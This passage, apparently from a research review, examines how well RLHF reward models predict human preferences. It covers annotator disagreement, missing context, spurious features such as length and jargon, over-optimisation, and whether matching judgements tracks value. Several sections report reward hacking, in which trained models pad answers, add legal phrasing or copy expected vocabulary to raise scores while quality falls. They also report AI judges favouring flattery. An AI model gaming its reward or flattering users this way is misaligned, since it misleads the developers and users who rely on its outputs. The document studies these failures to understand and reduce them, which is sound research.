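The chat result is at the top of the range that 65% agreement would allow. Since the test leaves out ties, its users probably had clearer preferences than most annotators, so reward models may still have some room to improve. The chat result also dates from 2024 and comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. HHH looks much easier, presumably because many of its pairs have a fairly clear answer.

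Harm may be easier to predict than helpfulness, at least in clear cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a harmlessness model that scored the safe response higher in 96% of jailbreak pairs, while their helpfulness model was 73% accurate on helpfulness. But each jailbreak pair contained an obviously harmful response and a safe one, so the 96% figure doesn't cover requests that annotators disagree about, such as a question about drug doses that could come from a nurse or from someone at risk.

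The travel plans allow the most careful calculation. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 71.7% of the plans. *TripScore* assumes that each plan has a correct verdict, which an annotator gives with probability *r*, and that errors fall evenly on the two other verdicts. Two annotators then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)² / 2

Setting this equal to 0.717 gives an *r* of 0.839, so even a model that always gave the correct verdict would match a single annotator only 84% of the time. The tested model matched annotators 60.3% of the time. Under these assumptions, that means it gave the correct verdict for 68.9% of the plans, or 82% as often as a human annotator.

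The adjustment depends heavily on the assumption that every plan is equally hard to judge. As a check, *TripScore* uses the formula to predict how often all three annotators would agree, and the prediction matches the observed rate of 59%. But the rate would be almost the same, at 58%, if people were unanimous about 43% of the plans and split evenly between two verdicts on the rest. The noise ceiling would then be 72% instead of 84%. The model was therefore between 11 and 24 points below its ceiling, so a good part of its error was avoidable in either case.

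### Stories, sympathy and moral cases

In tests by Fein and colleagues, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model predicted human judgements with 78% accuracy, and a generative one did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge without special training, reached 73%. Asking the generative model to reason before judging lowered its accuracy to 72%, although written reasoning usually helps with mathematics.

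Upvotes aren't direct comparisons, since someone who votes for one story may never have seen the other. Earlier stories also have longer to collect votes. The team therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, required a clear gap in votes, and balanced the lengths of the winners and losers. When the team skipped some of these steps, reward models levelled off at 65 to 70%, even with up to 1.03 million training pairs instead of about 44,000. Posting time was hidden context that affected the votes, and removing its influence helped more than adding data.

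The reward model did much worse on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each batch. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared the two stories, and 56.4% of the time they chose the one the reward model had picked as best.

The model may have learned more than how to predict Reddit votes, because an average agreement of 56% is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. If readers split 56 to 44 in favour of the model's choice on every pair, it picked the more popular story every time, and no model could have scored higher. If readers were unanimous about each pair, it was wrong about 44% of them. The votes for each pair would show which case is closer to the truth. Even in the first case, readers only slightly preferred the stories that the model ranked highest to those it ranked lowest.

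Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained reward models to judge empathy in conversations with an AI companion. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality and graded them, and the annotator who had worked on each conversation verified the results. The larger of the team's two reward models chose the better reply 93.3% of the time on conversations like those in training, but only 69.0% of the time when another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the replies. The accuracy of WorldPM, an existing reward model, also fell, from 98.0% to 78.3%. Gemini reached 92.0% on the Kimi replies, so the verdicts were predictable from the text, though some of its accuracy may come from applying the same standard of empathy it had used to produce the data.

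A drop of that size matters in practice because RLHF changes the language model whose outputs the reward model scores. After enough training, every response comes from a slightly different model than the ones whose outputs the annotators read.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that human disagreement explains every poor result. It measures how closely models' scores follow human ones on 500 items, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. One reward model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.246 on the full set and only 0.108 on roughly the most disputed two-thirds. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a ranking is harder to match when people disagree about it. But an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.431 on the full set, so disagreement can't have limited the reward model to 0.246.

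COMETH is the closest comparison for moral verdicts. It predicted the majority verdict about 60% of the time, but it isn't a reward model and its scenarios aren't AI outputs. Moral disagreement can also severely limit how accurately any model predicts individual verdicts. Only 59% of the judges gave the most common verdict on the farmer who shoots a stranger, so a predictor that knew nothing about each judge could be right about at most 59% of them.

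### Telling people what the user wanted

Annotators sometimes disagree because they imagine different users. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure, and an annotator who doesn't know who is asking has to guess. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) tested whether people agree more when they don't have to guess.

Researchers sampled 3,580 questions from five datasets used to test language models. GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. Three AI models all classified 1,881 questions as needing more context, and wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". For each of three pairs of language models, three people compared the two models' responses to each of 100 questions. Some saw only the question, while others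 also saw about nine follow-up answers.

Agreement here means the share of votes that matched the most common verdict. Without context, agreement was 66 to 71%, depending on the pair of language models. Showing people the context raised agreement by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, and letting the language models see the context too raised it by 3.0 to 8.7 points. Only the 8.7-point increase was statistically significant.

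Three people choosing at random would average between 63% and 75% on this measure, depending on how often they declared a tie, so the starting figures mean that people's verdicts on underspecified questions were not far from arbitrary. Nine extra facts helped only a little, perhaps partly because the facts were invented. An annotator who learns that an imaginary user wants a mid-range holiday in Switzerland still has to decide which itinerary that user would like.

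AI judges responded more strongly to context than people did. When they saw the context for the same responses, their agreement rose by 7.8 to 10.6 points and their overall preference reversed for all three pairs of language models. For example, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it. People's preferences hardly changed when they saw the same context for the same kind of responses. They preferred GPT-4o 40% of the time without it and 41% with it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges systematically check whether a response meets each stated requirement. If so, an experiment that uses AI judges in place of people will exaggerate how much context changes human verdicts.

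### Telling reward models what the user wanted

A reward model can go wrong about a comparison in two ways once context matters. It can guess the wrong context, or it can misjudge the responses in the right one. Pitis and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses in the actual context *c*, and let Δ̂ be the reward model's estimate, which it makes for a guessed context *ĉ*. Then

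|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Suppose that a technical explanation is worth 2 points more than a simple one to the expert who asked for it. A reward model would estimate the difference at 1.5 if its input identified her as an expert. Without that information, it scores the explanations as if for a beginner and estimates −1, an error of 3 points. Supplying the context would remove 2.5 points of that error. The remaining 0.5 comes from the model's inaccurate estimate of what experts want.

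To measure the first part, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses whose order reverses with the context. For example, one essay in favour of pineapple on pizza covers nutrition and history, and another covers the economics of the food industry. The first suits a student in a nutrition class, and the second suits one entering a business competition. Without the context, every model did about as well as chance. With it, the results on new pairs were:

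| Judge | Context is a stated criterion | Context is a description of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| People (100 pairs of each type) | 97% | 95% |
| UltraRM, an existing reward model | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 75% |
| Reward model trained to use context | 98.5% | 96% |

People's results show that the context settles these comparisons. UltraRM was 9 points less accurate than people when given a criterion such as "considers the economic impact", and 18 points less accurate when it had to work out the criterion from the situation. Extra training removed the gap, which suggests that the failure isn't built into reward models. However, the training and test pairs came from the same procedure, and Pitis and colleagues say they designed the pairs to be easy to judge in context.

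Existing models sometimes ignored the context altogether. UltraRM matched 72% of Chatbot Arena users' choices even when the instructions said to rate responses at random, which would have matched about half. It also matched 72% when the instructions said to rate bad responses higher.

Adding context improved predictions of real choices much less. For each Chatbot Arena comparison, the context was GPT-4's guess, based on the prompt and both answers, about what the user might have wanted. The four models that were most accurate without context gained 0.9 to 1.7 points, while weaker ones gained 3 to 8. On HHH, where the context described the quality being tested, the specially trained reward model's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%, a difference of about seven pairs.

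When GPT-4 was shown which answer the user had chosen before it described the context, the trained model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose to 90.9%. This gain doesn't reliably measure the value of knowing the true context, because a description written to explain a choice may reveal the choice. But a context guessed without seeing the choice adds little new information, since the reward model could have made a similar guess. The gain from asking users what they wanted should lie between the gains from these two kinds of description.

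Other work uses "context-aware" for methods that supply no new facts. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write criteria for each prompt, such as depth of explanation, before it scores the responses. This improved results on RewardBench by 2.1%. The criteria may help a judge concentrate on what matters, but they don't provide missing facts about the user, such as whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure.

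### A full profile and the one relevant line

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can find the relevant fact among many others. It used 288 user profiles, each with four style preferences and about 200 value statements based on answers to the World Values Survey. A typical statement is that God is not important in the user's life. Each test pair contains two responses that differ in values, style or both, and the profile determines which one is correct.

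The best judge chose correctly no more than 75% of the time when given the full profile, and over 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. With the full profile, the judges either overlooked the relevant statements or gave them too little weight. Human disagreement and missing context can't explain the difference, because the input included the full profile, which determines the correct answer. When a response expressed the user's values in a style she disliked, the judges tended to put style ahead of values.

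The 99% figure is partly a result of selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant information. People checked a sample and considered 98.6% of it valid, but nobody with these profiles chose between the responses. The judges were fairly small models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, and two reward models with 8 billion parameters. Writing out its reasoning improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 5 to 6 points when it was given the user's values, so stronger reasoning models may well do better.

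*Echo-N1* reports a reward model that did worse with context, but the model's task was to tell whether a person or a machine had written a reply. Without the earlier conversation, it was right 90.8% of the time on an ordinary test and 90.6% on a set of deliberately difficult examples. With the conversation, it scored 89.5% and 31.3%. Who wrote a reply is a question of fact, so the comparison doesn't show how context affects the prediction of evaluative judgements. The paper's results for empathy don't include a version without context.

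Zhang and colleagues nevertheless preferred to train with the reward model with context, although it was less accurate and had failed most of the difficult examples. A language model trained against it balanced naturalness and coherence better. One trained against the reward model without context learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation.

### Knowing who is judging

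Apparent noise in labels can also become predictable when the annotator's identity is known. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content. For each of five themes, such as care or loyalty, a label records whether the tweet expresses the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Most tweets had three or four annotators, who often disagreed.

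The team trained three versions of BERT, a language model, to predict individual labels on new tweets. The first version used only the text. The second also learned how often each annotator uses each label. The third learned a separate way of processing the text for each annotator. They averaged 62.6, 66.8 and 72.8 on macro F1, a measure out of 100 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The largest gain was on purity, from 56.3 to 72.9.

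Much of the apparent noise was therefore a lasting difference between annotators. The second version's 4.2-point gain may not carry over to comparisons of AI outputs, where an annotator's general severity cancels out. The further 6-point gain is more relevant because it comes from annotators reacting differently to particular texts.

The method needs a lot of data from each person. Ren and colleagues' annotators each labelled about 5,000 tweets on average, and the model cannot represent anyone who wasn't in its training data. Some groups of annotators also never labelled the same tweets, so an annotator's identity may have given the model information about the topic as well as about her moral views.

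A short profile of a person might be enough to predict their judgements. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons on behalf of five invented users, then infer each user's profile from some of those labels. Their reward model matched 53% of the labels without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two comparisons, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real people are unlikely to follow a written profile as faithfully as GPT-4 Turbo did, so inferring a useful profile for them would probably take more comparisons.

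### How much of the error each cause explains

The travel plans give the clearest estimate of how much of the error is due to disagreement. The model mispredicted the annotator's verdict 39.7% of the time, and a perfect predictor with the same input would have been wrong between 16% and 28% of the time. Disagreement therefore accounts for between 41% and 71% of the error. In ordinary chat comparisons, it may account for nearly all of the error if users disagree as often as annotators usually do.

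Much of the disagreement may result from missing context, so missing context shouldn't be counted as a separate share. Annotators who picture different users will disagree about the same two responses, as will annotators with different tastes. Context probably matters more than the gains of a point or two from guessed context suggest, because GPT-4 was guessing why Chatbot Arena users had asked their questions, whereas the users knew.

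Failure to use the available context is the smallest problem in ordinary tests, which supply hardly any, and the largest in tests where the context decides the answer. In those tests, UltraRM, GPT-4 Turbo and the best judge that Ghate and colleagues tested scored 7 to 25 points lower than people or judges that saw only the relevant facts. A developer who adds a user's profile to the input of an existing reward model will therefore get only part of the benefit. The developer also needs training comparisons in which the profile affects which response is preferred.

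One experiment could measure all three causes on the same data. The person who asks a question would write down what she wants before seeing two responses, choose between them, and choose again some weeks later. How often she repeats her choice would give a ceiling for the reward model's accuracy. Any improvement in the model's predictions when it is given her note would measure how much it had lacked context it could use. Other people could predict her choice from the same note, and any advantage they had over the model would show how much of the available information it had failed to use.

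## Which features of an output do reward models respond to?

A reward model can predict people's choices well while responding to the wrong features of an output. For example, a reward model that always scores the longer of two answers higher will often be right, since good answers tend to include more, but it will be wrong when the longer answer is a bad one that has been padded. This mistake may barely show on ordinary responses but do a lot of harm once a language model is trained to maximize the reward model's scores.

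### Four ways for length to matter

A non-evaluative feature can be related to a verdict in four ways, and length can play all four roles.

Length itself can make a response good. An actor who asks for a two-minute monologue needs about 300 words, so a 50-word monologue is worse simply because it is too short.

Length can *enable* something else to make a response good. Instructions for replacing a tap are good partly because they tell the reader to turn off the water. That warning and the other steps wouldn't fit into ten words, but the length isn't a further merit. Jonathan Dancy explains enablers with promises. A promise gives someone a reason to do what they promised only if nobody forced them to make it, but the absence of force isn't a second reason to do it.

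Length can also be a *sign* of quality. People who know a lot about a medicine usually have more to say about its side effects, so a reader who can't check either of two answers has some reason to trust the longer one. Finally, length can *sway* a judge without giving her any reason to prefer the longer answer. A tired annotator may choose a padded answer because it looks thorough, even if she would say that padding makes answers worse.

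### Padding an answer on purpose

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons can't show whether a reward model responds to a quality people value or to a feature that usually accompanies it. Suppose that people choose the more complete of two answers 75% of the time, and that the more complete answer is also the longer one in 95% of pairs. A reward model that responds only to completeness will match 75% of their choices. One that responds only to length will match 72.5% (0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 25%), and few developers would see anything wrong with it.

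A developer can tell the two models apart by adding empty phrases to an answer and changing nothing else. The first model's score will stay the same, and the second's will rise. She can then show people both versions. If they don't prefer the padded one, length was at most a sign or an enabler of something else people valued in the original data. If they do prefer it, the added length either improves the answer or sways them without improving it, and rewriting can't show which. To find out, she would have to ask whether they stand by their choice once they know that the extra words add nothing.

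Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this kind of test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user (sycophancy). A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared these two rewrites so that both versions would carry the rewriting model's quirks. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human verdict. The four reward models tested were all trained on the same set of comparisons, Skywork v0.2.

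The reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, but the rate varied widely by feature. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and contradicted the majority on only 12.6% of these pairs. A list helps a reader find one item quickly, so this preference may not be a bias. On jargon and vagueness, the models contradicted the majority more than half the time, because they favoured both far more than people did. Length, the most notorious of the five features, had a fairly weak effect, with models choosing the padded version 60.1% of the time.

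A reward model can disagree with people on particular pairs without being biased. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, yet they went against the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Much of that disagreement is probably noise, because when two answers differ only in flattery, three people may split two to one and another three might split the other way. The AI judges in the study, by contrast, were clearly biased toward flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

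### Biases already in the labels

A reward model's bias can come from the people who supplied the labels or from the model itself. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, the response with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the two features, people preferred lists more strongly than before and jargon less strongly. This suggests that jargon in the original data mainly accompanied some other quality that people wanted, and that the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

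In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in seven preference datasets without choosing the features beforehand. They converted both responses in a pair into lists of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and used a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference with, on average, four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length. These few features per pair were enough to achieve about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

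The preferences people express vary heavily between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, but hurt it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raise the chance of winning by 19 points, while refusing a request lowers it by 31. People also differ within a dataset. Annotators for Community Alignment mostly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A reward model that correctly learns the general preference for lists will still misjudge what those annotators want.

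In Community Alignment, emphasising eco-friendly options lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so mentioning sustainability was a sign that a response was off topic. A reward model could easily learn to penalise such advice even when someone asks how to travel with lower emissions.

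Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are correlations, but they also ran an experiment that changed the labels and kept the model the same. Many of the refusals that LMArena users voted against were proper refusals of harmful requests. A reward model trained on the votes learned this preference and scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. When the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, a model trained on the altered data scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed.

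Labels can also weaken a bias that a model already has. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small, 435-million-parameter reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features: two "targets" that the developers wanted the model to learn, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoilers", such as eloquence and a positive tone. Among responses to the same prompt, harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points before training and 0.81 points afterwards.

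Eloquence is called a spoiler because of what the developers wanted from this dataset, but it would be a merit in a wedding speech. A regression doesn't hold the rest of a response constant, so Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the style of 1% of the pairs. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell by three points, and only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect. If the rejected response became more positive, the odds of a new mistake rose by a factor of 1.12. This small bias would raise a 10% risk of a mistake to 11%.

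The same model gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. Some of these failures may be the annotators' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73% of all pairs as having no relevant difference between the two responses. Among the rest, its labels matched the annotators' choices on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those that the reward model ranked wrongly both times. Either the annotators mislabelled many of those pairs, or the two models share a bias that the annotators don't have.

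### Biases the model brings with it

A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the models' vocabularies contain between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. The models also overvalued common words.

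References to some groups, such as "Black people" and "Jews", received low scores. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have accidentally caused this. If hateful text in the training data often named these groups, a model could have learned to treat the names as signs of harm, much as a model could learn from the sustainability labels to mark down environmental advice.

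One difference between the reward models depended on which language model they were built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and with communion, such as "love" and "family". Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, reward models built from Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built from Google's Gemma. Llama and Gemma themselves showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the words.

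To rule out the labels as the cause, the team trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma on the same 77,000 Skywork comparisons, with identical settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons reduced the gap substantially, but a reward model built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A large gap also remained between two existing models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text.

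The two reward models were trained on identical labels, so at least part of the difference between them comes from their base models. The experiment doesn't show which of the two is further from human opinion, because that would require people's own rankings of the words. Ordinary preference data presumably contains few comparisons of "love" with "freedom", so the labels don't settle how to rank them and the reward model keeps its base model's tendencies. The same could happen with any subjects that annotators rarely compare.

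A base model may also overrate text like its own. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, tested how well Qwen 3.6-27B rates critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Human experts had rated 100 of the critiques 0.1 or less out of 1. Qwen gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by language models and 10% of those written by people. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it rated none of them that high.

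Qwen may have used fluent, confident prose as a sign of good reasoning. But judge models had filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, so the weak critiques that remained were partly ones that AI judges tend to overrate. Rewording the critiques also hardly changed Qwen's ratings, even before training. This is evidence against particular phrases being the cause, although a confident tone or neat structure can survive rewording.

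### When a language model learns to produce the signs

A feature such as length is a useful sign of quality only while something connects the two. Knowledgeable people write longer answers because they have more to say. RLHF can break this connection, because it makes anything that raises the reward model's score more likely, and a language model can usually make an answer longer more easily than it can make it better informed.

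*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a language model can produce three responses to a prompt. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which response C has a lot of.

| Response | How often the model writes it | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
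| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the responses that the language model ordinarily writes, this reward model looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 between score and quality. But its highest score goes to the worst response. Suppose that the language model now writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-*n*. The averages are then:

| Responses to choose from | Average score | Average quality |
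|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Mild selection mostly replaces B with A, so quality improves. With 100 responses to choose from, C is almost always among them and gets the highest score. The score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watched only the score couldn't tell when to stop increasing the number of responses.

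Researchers call this over-optimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the classic measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023 showed that the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Experiments like these usually use a more trusted evaluator in place of the true reward, because asking people at every stage would be too expensive.

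The pattern still appears in recent work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on scores from written checklists rather than from a learned reward model. On medical questions, the trusted score rose to 31.2% at around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a steeper fall in a model trained for legal reasoning, whose accuracy on 320 new examples dropped by 43 points while its training reward rose. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal phrasing. In a lawyer's memo, these are decent signs that the writer has done the research.

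*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no damage. The effect of optimisation on quality depends on whether the model's errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common. Quality may rise and then fall, but it may also keep improving, decline from the beginning, or decline and then recover.

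Training on more comparisons delays the damage, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest true reward each achieved through best-of-*n*, with *n* up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%, so the exact formula is uncertain. Under either formula, each further gain needs many times more data than the last.

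Developers can also train a reward model to ignore particular features. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training comparisons in which a language model had inserted an unwanted feature, such as jargon, into the rejected response. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new comparisons always put the added list in the rejected response, although people often like lists.

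That method works only for features that somebody has already thought of. *BiasReducer* (2026) also starts from seven predefined attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and agreement. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations of a reward model's scores and tests them by rewriting responses. From 50 pairs, it identified six features that a language model might exploit. Finding such features early is worthwhile because once a developer has removed the familiar ones, training will push the language model towards those that remain.

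### Right verdicts with unsound critiques

Some generative reward models write a critique before choosing a response, so anyone can read their reasons. These reasons are often poor even when the choice is right, which makes them less useful than they seem for identifying the features a model responds to. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model compares two explanations of the French Revolution, judges both factually correct, and chooses the one with the better structure. A person chose the same explanation because the other contained historical errors.

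To find out how common this is, the paper compares models' critiques with ones that people wrote for the same pairs, and counts a critique as flawed if it differs too much from the human one. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, the same kind of check almost never found a right answer with invalid reasoning. A model that guesses between two responses will be right half the time, but a guess is unlikely to solve a mathematical problem, which has countless wrong answers.

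Luck may explain most of the 26% of Gemini's correct verdicts that came with a flawed critique. Suppose a model either finds the decisive point and gives the right verdict, or misses it and guesses. Gemini chose correctly on 82% of the pairs in this dataset, so it would have guessed on 36% and been right on half of those. These lucky guesses would make up 22% of its correct verdicts. The same calculation for Claude, which was 80% accurate, gives 25%, nine points below the measured figure. Relying on signs such as good structure could explain the difference, because a judge that does so is right more often than one that guesses.

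Some of the critiques counted as flawed may also be sound. Two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons, and a model gets no credit for a valid point that the human critic missed. The measure relied on another AI model to compare critiques. In a check on 49 hand-labelled critiques, versions of the measure that used Gemini were right between 80% and 94% of the time.

Rewarding a model for good reasons as well as right verdicts helps. In the paper's main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that earned extra reward when its critiques resembled human ones chose correctly on 73.8% of the pairs, compared with 71.3% for a model trained only on verdicts. Its critiques used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. When each reward model was used to train a language model, four AI judges chose the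 answers of the one trained with human-like critiques 52% of the time and the other's 39% of the time. The chosen model's answers were also shorter, so padding can't explain the preference.

A model can learn to write critiques that resemble a human's without learning to judge well. The team avoided scoring critiques by how many of the human's points they included, because this tended to encourage reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar case. Changing the prompt raised the measured match between a model's reasons and the expected ones from 23% to 80%, but the model had copied the expected vocabulary and was no better at finding defects.

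A reward model may write a sound critique but base its verdict on something else. For example, it could write that one explanation of the French Revolution is more accurate but choose it because it is longer. Padding the less accurate explanation would test this. If the verdict switched, the original choice had depended on length, even though the model had cited accuracy in its critique.

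## Does matching people's judgements amount to tracking what is good?

Even a reward model that correctly predicted every verdict people gave on AI outputs could give a high score to a bad answer, if people mistakenly judged that answer good.

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks distinguishes the question "Does it satisfy a preference?" from "Is it good?". He points out that people have at various times collectively preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or gender. A model that predicted those people's verdicts perfectly would have given high scores to arguments for slavery. Sparks allows that the two questions can coincide in a narrow activity. For someone trying to win at chess, a good move is one that makes winning more likely. But people ask assistants about almost everything, and no definition of "good" of that kind covers all their requests.

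### Perfect prediction on three views of value

If realists are right that there are facts about value, judges can get them wrong, and a perfect predictor of their judgements is only as reliable as they are. If annotators recognise the better of two answers about a drug's dose 70% of the time, so will the model. Training on majority verdicts can improve on this. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 11 annotators has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 25% of the time. A realist should therefore want judges who know the subject and don't all share the same misconception.

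Dispositional theories define value as what people would favour under suitable conditions. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume made the standard in the arts the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with good sense, delicate taste, long practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. If a reward model were trained on the verdicts of everyone present, those of the two best tasters would count as noise.

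David Lewis proposed a different test in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). Something is a value, he suggested, if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't desires the cigarette without valuing it. Similarly, an annotator may choose a flattering answer while wishing she didn't enjoy flattery, so her label records what she desires rather than what she values. Lewis's judges needn't be experts, since the "we" in his theory is people like us. He left open whether everyone would value the same things under these conditions.

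On a dispositional theory, what is good is what people would judge to be good under suitable conditions. A reward model that predicts only the verdicts annotators give in an ordinary working day tracks value only where those verdicts match the ones they would give under suitable conditions. If the model can also predict what people would say under any conditions, its predictions for the suitable ones are correct about value by definition. Somebody still has to specify which conditions are suitable, because the model's predictions would be equally accurate for unsuitable ones, such as drunkenness.

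For an expressivist, a developer who says her reward model tracks what is good is endorsing the verdicts it predicts. Two developers could therefore agree on every fact about the model and its annotators but disagree about whether it tracks goodness. A developer's own reactions can still be mistaken on this view, since she can disapprove of relying on the reactions she has when tired.

Each of these views would lead a developer to hire different people to judge a eulogy that contains a joke. A realist would look for people with a record of sound judgement about grief and tact. Hume would want critics who had compared many eulogies and had nothing against the dead man. Lewis would choose people like the mourners, have them vividly imagine sitting through the service, and then ask whether they wanted to be people who liked such a joke. An expressivist would choose judges whose sensibility she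 endorsed. Annotators who read the eulogy on a screen between two coding questions don't obviously meet any of these descriptions.

### Was this label wrong?

Developers seldom state a theory of value, but they have to decide what to do with labels they disagree with. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about some fact, including what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

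Suppose a user asks for a line from a popular song that contains an offensive word. Response A prints the word and response B replaces it with asterisks. An annotator prefers A. The designers would prefer B, but 70% of the public would also prefer A.

If the labeller's job is to extend the designers' judgement, her label is wrong, and Coyne says the designers have no reason not to overrule it. If her job is to report what the community finds acceptable, the label is right, however many designers disagree. If she is one member of a representative sample, neither choice would have been an error, because 30 of every 100 votes in an accurate sample of this public should be for B.

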